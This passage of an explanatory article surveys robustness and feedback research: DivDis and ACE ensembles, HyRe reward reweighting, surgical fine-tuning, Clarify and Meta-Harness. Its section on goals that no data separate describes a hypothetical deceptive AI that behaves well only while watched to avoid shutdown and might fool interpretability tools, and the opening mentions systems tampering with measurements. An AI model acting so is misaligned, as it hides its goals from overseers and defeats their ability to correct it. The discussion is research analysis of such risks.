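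The probe's advantage may not last, because it learns from botched tampering, in which the system altered some measurements and not others, and a more careful system might leave no such traces. ACE and DivDis use only the trusted labels and unlabelled examples. The task also removes the need for a human to choose between the two heads. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so when the heads disagree, the one that predicts "bad" is the one to trust.

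### Tuning, data and architecture

A developer has to choose how strongly to diversify the heads without seeing the target labels. Lee and colleagues argued that accuracy on held-out source data is a good enough guide. Daniels and colleagues dispute this for cases where the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label in the source data, because a head that uses that feature already scores perfectly there. They found roughly no correlation between DivDis's loss on source data and its error on target data across five datasets.

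Both findings can be true. Source accuracy falls when the push for diversity is so strong that the heads stop fitting the labels, so it can be used to rule out settings that are too high. But two identical heads may fit the source data perfectly, so it can't be used to rule out settings that are too low. Daniels and colleagues instead add the loss on unlabelled target data. For ACE this tracked target accuracy almost perfectly, but for DivDis it was reliable only near the mix rate the method assumes.

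Benoit and colleagues found that the unlabelled data could change accuracy by up to 30 points, and that the choice of network and pretraining mattered nearly as much. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects. No network was best on both, and performance on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, did not predict which would work. They found a similar dependence in D-BAT, where changing only the unlabelled data reversed which of two architectures succeeded.

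Adding more heads did not help DivDis on completely correlated Waterbirds. With the second-best network, it scored 49.4% on its worst group with two heads and 48.4% with five, and 64 heads made things worse. A proof in the same paper shows why diversity alone guarantees so little. With four target images, there are six ways to be right on exactly two and one way to be wrong on all four. Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two images, so the set is diverse, yet no rule in it beats guessing. The same construction gives up to 2n − 1 useless rules for n images, and a flexible enough network could fit the source data with any of them. DivDis works in practice because networks tend to learn some rules and not others, the same bias that causes the original problem.

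### When no data separate the goals

All of these tests used target data on which the rules disagreed. Benoit and colleagues note that as the share of such data falls to zero, both DivDis and D-BAT drop to chance, and no choice of loss weight can fix this.

The most worrying form of goal misgeneralization may be this case. Rohin Shah and colleagues compare two very capable systems. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves well until it can pursue its own goal without being shut down. The two would act identically throughout training and on any target data collected while the deceptive system believed that someone was watching.

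Developers could try to create the missing examples. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) did this for images, training ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on pictures from a generative model. The ensembles became about as diverse as those trained on real images in which the features were uncorrelated. For this to work on a deceptive system, though, the system would have to mistake the artificial situation for a real opportunity. Rohin Shah and colleagues look for evidence other than behaviour. They argue that a system that deceives its developers must in some sense know that they would object, and that tools that read its internal computation, or other models that help to evaluate it, might expose that knowledge. They add that a system might learn to deceive those tools as well.

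### From one intended goal to many users

Lee later applied the idea of several heads to human preferences. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024; first posted as "Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting") starts from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. People disagree, so data pooled from many of them fit several valid standards. The aim is now to find the mixture of heads that suits a particular user or task, rather than the one intended rule.

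Their method, HyRe, attaches 100 small heads to a reward model. Each head adds a trainable part to a random part that stays fixed, and the random parts make the heads differ on new inputs. HyRe then needs a few labelled comparisons from the user. If head k gets Eₖ of them wrong, its weight becomes

wₖ = exp(−Eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ)

A head with one mistake therefore counts e³ (about 20) times as much as a head with four. The network does not change, and the extra computation is under 1%.

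HyRe drops the DivDis penalty. Lee and colleagues write that in early experiments, explicitly pushing heads apart often overpowered the training signal and produced heads that were "diverse but inaccurate". *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) similarly reports that more disagreement went with lower average accuracy unless someone then selected among the models. HyRe also keeps many heads instead of choosing one. When the team put almost all the weight on a single head, accuracy with 20 labels was 92.9%, compared with 93.7% under the normal formula.

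The main test was RewardBench, a suite of 27 preference datasets. The table gives overall accuracy for two reward models, by the number of labels per dataset.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

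The gains are real but small. For the smaller model, using one label per dataset made the result worse, and using five per dataset (135 in total) only just made up for the drop in performance from adding the heads. The last column shows results with weights set using the test answers. These results show that the heads contain much more useful variation than can be found with a few labels.

A test on helpfulness and harmlessness shows the trade-off between goals more clearly. With equal weights, the heads agreed with human judgments of helpfulness 66.3% of the time and of harmlessness 50.9% of the time. Reweighting for harmlessness raised agreement on harmlessness to 57.7% and lowered agreement on helpfulness to 64.2%. Fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73.3% on harmlessness but cut agreement on helpfulness to 32.1%.

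HyRe helped much less with the kind of shift that DivDis addresses. On four of the real-world WILDS datasets, reweighting gave almost no improvement over equal weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads may not have learned the right rule for those shifts, in which case no weighting can recover it. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. DivDis had reached 90.4% on the same dataset, but in a different setup that included unlabelled training images.

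## Fine-tuning selected layers and correcting models in plain language

When no head has learned the right rule, the developer has to change the network itself, usually by fine-tuning it on a small set of labelled target examples. In 2022, developers commonly fine-tuned only the last few layers, assuming that what the earlier layers had learned would still be useful.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found cases where training only a network's first layers worked better than training all of them. They fine-tuned a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, on 1,000 photographs with blur, noise, frost and similar damage. Training only the first block of layers gave 82.8% accuracy on other damaged photographs, compared with 79.9% for training the whole network. Lee and Annie Chen, the joint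 lead authors, use the term "surgical fine-tuning" for training a few neighbouring layers and freezing the rest.

### Why training fewer layers can help

Surgical fine-tuning picks a set S of layers and minimizes the error on the target examples by changing only the parameters θᵢ of those layers:

min over θᵢ (i ∈ S) of L_target(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Full fine-tuning is the case in which S contains every layer, so it can reach any solution that surgical fine-tuning can. But many settings of a large network fit only a few hundred labeled examples, and full fine-tuning may find one that overwrites useful things the network learned from the source data. The target examples are underspecified too, and freezing layers rules out most of the settings that fit them.

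The best layers to train depend on what has changed. Blur alters the pixels in a photograph of a horse but not the arrangement of its head and legs, so only the early layers need training. If the photographs stay the same and only the labels change, the last layer needs training instead. Lee and colleagues tested this idea on corrupted inputs, on new subtypes of a class (such as vegetables that were not in the source data), and on changes in how features relate to labels. Most tests used 400 to 1,500 labelled target images.

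| What changed | Dataset | Best part to train | Accuracy, best part | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CIFAR-10-C | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Inputs | ImageNet-C | First block | 51.6% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| Subtypes | Living-17 | Middle block | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Subtypes | Entity-30 | Middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Labels | CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
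| Labels | Waterbirds | Last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Labels | CelebA (blond hair) | Last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The largest gain, 7.9 points, came on CIFAR-Flip, an artificial task in which the team replaced each label y with 9 − y. The gain on Living-17 was within the margin of error. The paper describes all of these figures as average accuracies, but those for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies. Before fine-tuning, the networks scored 31.7% on Waterbirds and 27.8% on CelebA, which is worse than guessing on balanced data with two labels.

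The Waterbirds result suggests that the network had already learned features of the birds, even though its predictions relied on the background. But the source data still contained the 240 mismatched images, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn those features if bird type and background were completely correlated.

Freezing layers mattered most in a test without target labels. The network adjusted to each image in turn by making its predictions on altered copies of that image more certain. Adjusting all layers this way reduced accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 46.5% to 1.8%, because the changes accumulated and distorted what the network had learned. Adjusting only the first block instead raised accuracy to 49.0%.

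The advantage was less consistent with larger networks and a better optimizer. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, training only the first (embedding) layer of a vision transformer on 100 labels gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. When the team switched to AdamW, which suits these networks better, the scores were 96.9% and 96.4% respectively, and the network reached 96.2% without any fine-tuning on target data. On the satellite images of FMoW, the largest network tested did best with all layers trained (52.9%, against 52.4% for the last three blocks). A smaller network still gained a lot from training only the last three blocks, partly because full fine-tuning was unstable.

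### The theory for two-layer networks

Lee and colleagues also analysed a network with two layers:

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A and leaves the labels unchanged. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, since BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx. Changing only v may not be enough. For example, if every entry of Bx was positive for every original input and A reverses the sign of the inputs, φ outputs only zeros, and no choice of v can recover the labels.

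The reverse holds when the inputs stay the same and the labels are multiplied by a number t. Replacing v with tv solves the task, but changing only B can fail. If t is −1 and every entry of v is positive, the network can't produce the negative outputs that the new labels require.

These results show that training the right layer alone can be enough, but they don't show that training both layers does any harm. To show that, the team used a simpler network without φ, whose output is v(b·x), where v is a single number and b is a vector. Half of the target inputs resemble the source data, and half point in directions that never occurred there. The target examples cover all the new directions but only some of the source directions.

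Fine-tuning leaves b unchanged in the source directions that the examples miss, so the old predictions there stay correct only if v stays the same too. But gradient descent in very small steps keeps v² − |b|² constant, so v must change whenever b changes length to fit the new directions. If v goes from 1 to 1.1, every prediction in a missed source direction becomes 10% too large. Training b alone keeps v fixed and brings the error to zero.

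The proof requires more than 10·d·ln(2/δ) target examples, where d is the number of new directions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With five new directions and a 5% chance of failure, 185 examples are enough if the source inputs vary in at least 186 directions. The theorem shows that the error of full fine-tuning stays above zero, but not that it is large. It covers only this idealized network.

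### Choosing the layers automatically

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block and labelled target data to compare the results. Auto-RGN, the team's automatic rule, needs only one run. For each set of weights it computes the relative gradient norm:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

Here g is the gradient of the target error and θ the current weights, so a layer's ratio is high when its gradient is large relative to its weights. At each pass through the data, the rule rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its rescaled ratio, so layers with low ratios change slowly.

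Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but by at most 1.8 points. It fell short of the best manual choice of layers by 6.1 points on CIFAR-Flip, 4.0 on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds, and was slightly ahead on Living-17. On the two datasets with spurious features, it was no better than full fine-tuning. A developer dealing with spurious features would still have to try the layers one by one, or know in advance that the last layer is usually the right one to tune.

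### Two follow-ups with little target data

Annie Chen and Lee were also joint lead authors of *Project and Probe* (2023), a method for when only a handful of target labels exist. It leaves a pretrained network unchanged and uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers, typically about a thousand. It uses the source data to find the direction in this space that best predicts the labels, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on. It then uses the target labels to fit a small classifier to these few directions. Unlike DivDis, which chooses one head, this classifier can mix several directions.

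Using fewer directions reduces the number of labels needed. In their analysis, the part of the error due to scarce data grows with √(d/M), where d is the number of directions and M is the number of target labels, so going from 1,024 directions to 16 makes that part eight times smaller. However, the chosen directions may leave out something the target data require, which is more likely when the shift is severe.

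With one target label per class on Living-17, the method reached 91.2%, compared with 87.1% for fitting a classifier to all the network's features. With five labels per class, the gap was 0.4 points. Gains on Living-17 and FMoW ranged from 0.4 to 4.7 points, although Chen and colleagues summarize their gains as 5–15%. The team also tuned its settings on further labelled target data, so the method used more labels than the reported number per class.

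*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), led jointly by Caroline Choi and Lee, searches for the training objective itself. It writes the objective as a weighted sum of nine terms, such as cross-entropy and the distance from the model's original weights. An optimizer tries hundreds of combinations in short fine-tuning runs and scores each on up to 1,000 labelled examples from a different distribution than the training data. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the best combination reached a macro F1 score of 52.0 on unfamiliar data, compared with 46.0 for the previous best method. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight.

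Much of AutoFT's benefit comes from using validation data from a shifted distribution. In a test with a smaller network, it scored 38.3 with validation images from another distribution and 35.8 with images from the training distribution. An objective found on FMoW scored 35.5 on iWildCam, barely above the 35.0 from ordinary fine-tuning. This limits AutoFT as a general recipe. As with the earlier finding about layers, the best way to fine-tune depended on the particular shift.

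### Clarify: describing the mistake in words

All these methods learn about the shift from labelled examples. *Clarify* instead asks a person to describe what the model is getting wrong. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) had already used written corrections for language models, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven such corrections raised accuracy on parts of a sentiment dataset by about 1 to 4 points.

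*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) explains its system using the example of a classifier that should separate squares from ovals but relies on colour. The user sees images of squares in two groups, those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. The first group is blue and the second is red, so the user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it" with "red".

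CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each image fits the description. The interface shows which images count as red and how well this separates the errors from the correct answers. If the separation is poor, the user can try another description.

The rest is automatic. Clarify applies the same description T and a threshold τ to the training images of that class and splits them into two subsets:

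D₁ = images with similarity to T above τ
D₂ = all the others

It then retrains the last layer to minimize the larger of the two average errors, max(L(D₁), L(D₂)). Each step trains only on the subset with the larger error, so a rule that works only for blue squares no longer gives a low error. This is close to Group DRO's worst-group training, except that the groups come from one phrase instead of a label on every image.

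The team tested Clarify with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The CelebA task was again to recognize blond hair.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training, balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
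| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best participant did about as well as Group DRO. The average participant raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 6.4 points and lost almost 12 points of average accuracy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they count only each person's best description, which the team identified by worst-group accuracy. A real user without group labels would have to rely on the score in the interface. Some participants wrote descriptions that were too general, or noticed only large, obvious objects.

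On CelebA, participants also found that the models often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, a problem the researchers had not planted or expected.

For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the researchers found and described 31 spurious features themselves. For example, one model recognized sliding doors in buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. Retraining with the 31 descriptions and no new images raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The retrained model still misclassified more than 70% of the difficult images, and the test doesn't show whether non-experts could have found the same features.

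Clarify can correct only mistakes that a person can notice and describe in a few words, and that CLIP can recognize. Lee and colleagues say CLIP's coverage of medical and scientific images is limited. They propose extending the approach to language models, whose overall behaviour is harder for a user to grasp quickly.

### From a single score to text feedback

In Clarify, one phrase applies to thousands of images, while an ordinary label applies to one. Lee now presents Clarify as an early example of feedback that describes what a system got wrong. He writes on his homepage that a score gives a verdict without diagnosing the problem.

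The fuller argument is in the post from Stanford AI Lab. A judge likes a cake's ganache but wants more cherries, and writes down "4/5". A five-point rating can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and this one doesn't tell the baker to add cherries, so the baker has to keep baking to find out what was missing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, usually handles an AI agent's work in the same way. A research task may run for half an hour and leave a detailed log of errors, which training then reduces to one number. The evaluator has often already worked out the reasons for the score, and writing them down takes little effort compared with another run.

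An explanation has no gradient, so standard training can't use it directly to adjust a network's weights. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) instead improves a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule, without changing the weights. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best so far and explains which is better and why. The method keeps the better version and includes every explanation in the next request to the model.

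The main test was to design molecules that bind to six proteins in a simulation and resemble usable drugs. The method scored 9.91 on average with full feedback and 8.17 with only "better" or "worse". This supports the argument, but the comparison favours text in two ways. First, the feedback included chemical properties and similar known compounds, so the model received extra facts as well as explanations. Second, a language model is not the best method for optimizing from scores alone. GP-BO, a specialized optimizer that uses scores and molecular structure, reached 9.46, which reduces the advantage of text from 1.74 points to 0.45.

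*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's harness, the code that controls what information the model stores, retrieves and receives. A coding agent rewrites this code repeatedly, with access to the full logs of every earlier attempt. On a text classification task, Lee and colleagues varied what the agent could read.

| Information available to the agent | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
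|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Written summaries added almost nothing, which complicates the case for text feedback. Lee and colleagues class *Feedback Descent* among the methods that compress feedback too much. They had at first preferred words to numbers, and by 2026 they preferred the complete record to any summary of it. The evidence for the later preference is one experiment on one task.

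In both systems, a score or a judge's preference still decides which candidate wins. Text helps the search find better candidates, but it can't show whether the score measures what people want. Clarify addresses that problem because a person specifies that a particular feature should not matter.

Later work has extended Meta-Harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to edit its own harness while solving tasks. It performs comparably to Meta-Harness on the same text classification task without a separate, more powerful coding agent. *HERO* (2026) uses Meta-Harness as a baseline, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses it to study where gains from better harnesses come from.

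Other groups have also used text feedback to update a model's weights. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained models either to match the answers they gave after reading a critique or to predict the critique itself. Both methods improved the models' first answers, given without a critique. *Text2Grad* links each critique to the words it concerns and uses it to adjust how the model handles them. It outperformed training on a single score in summarization, programming and question answering. These results support Lee's view that a single score wastes information, but they also show that reinforcement learning can use text.
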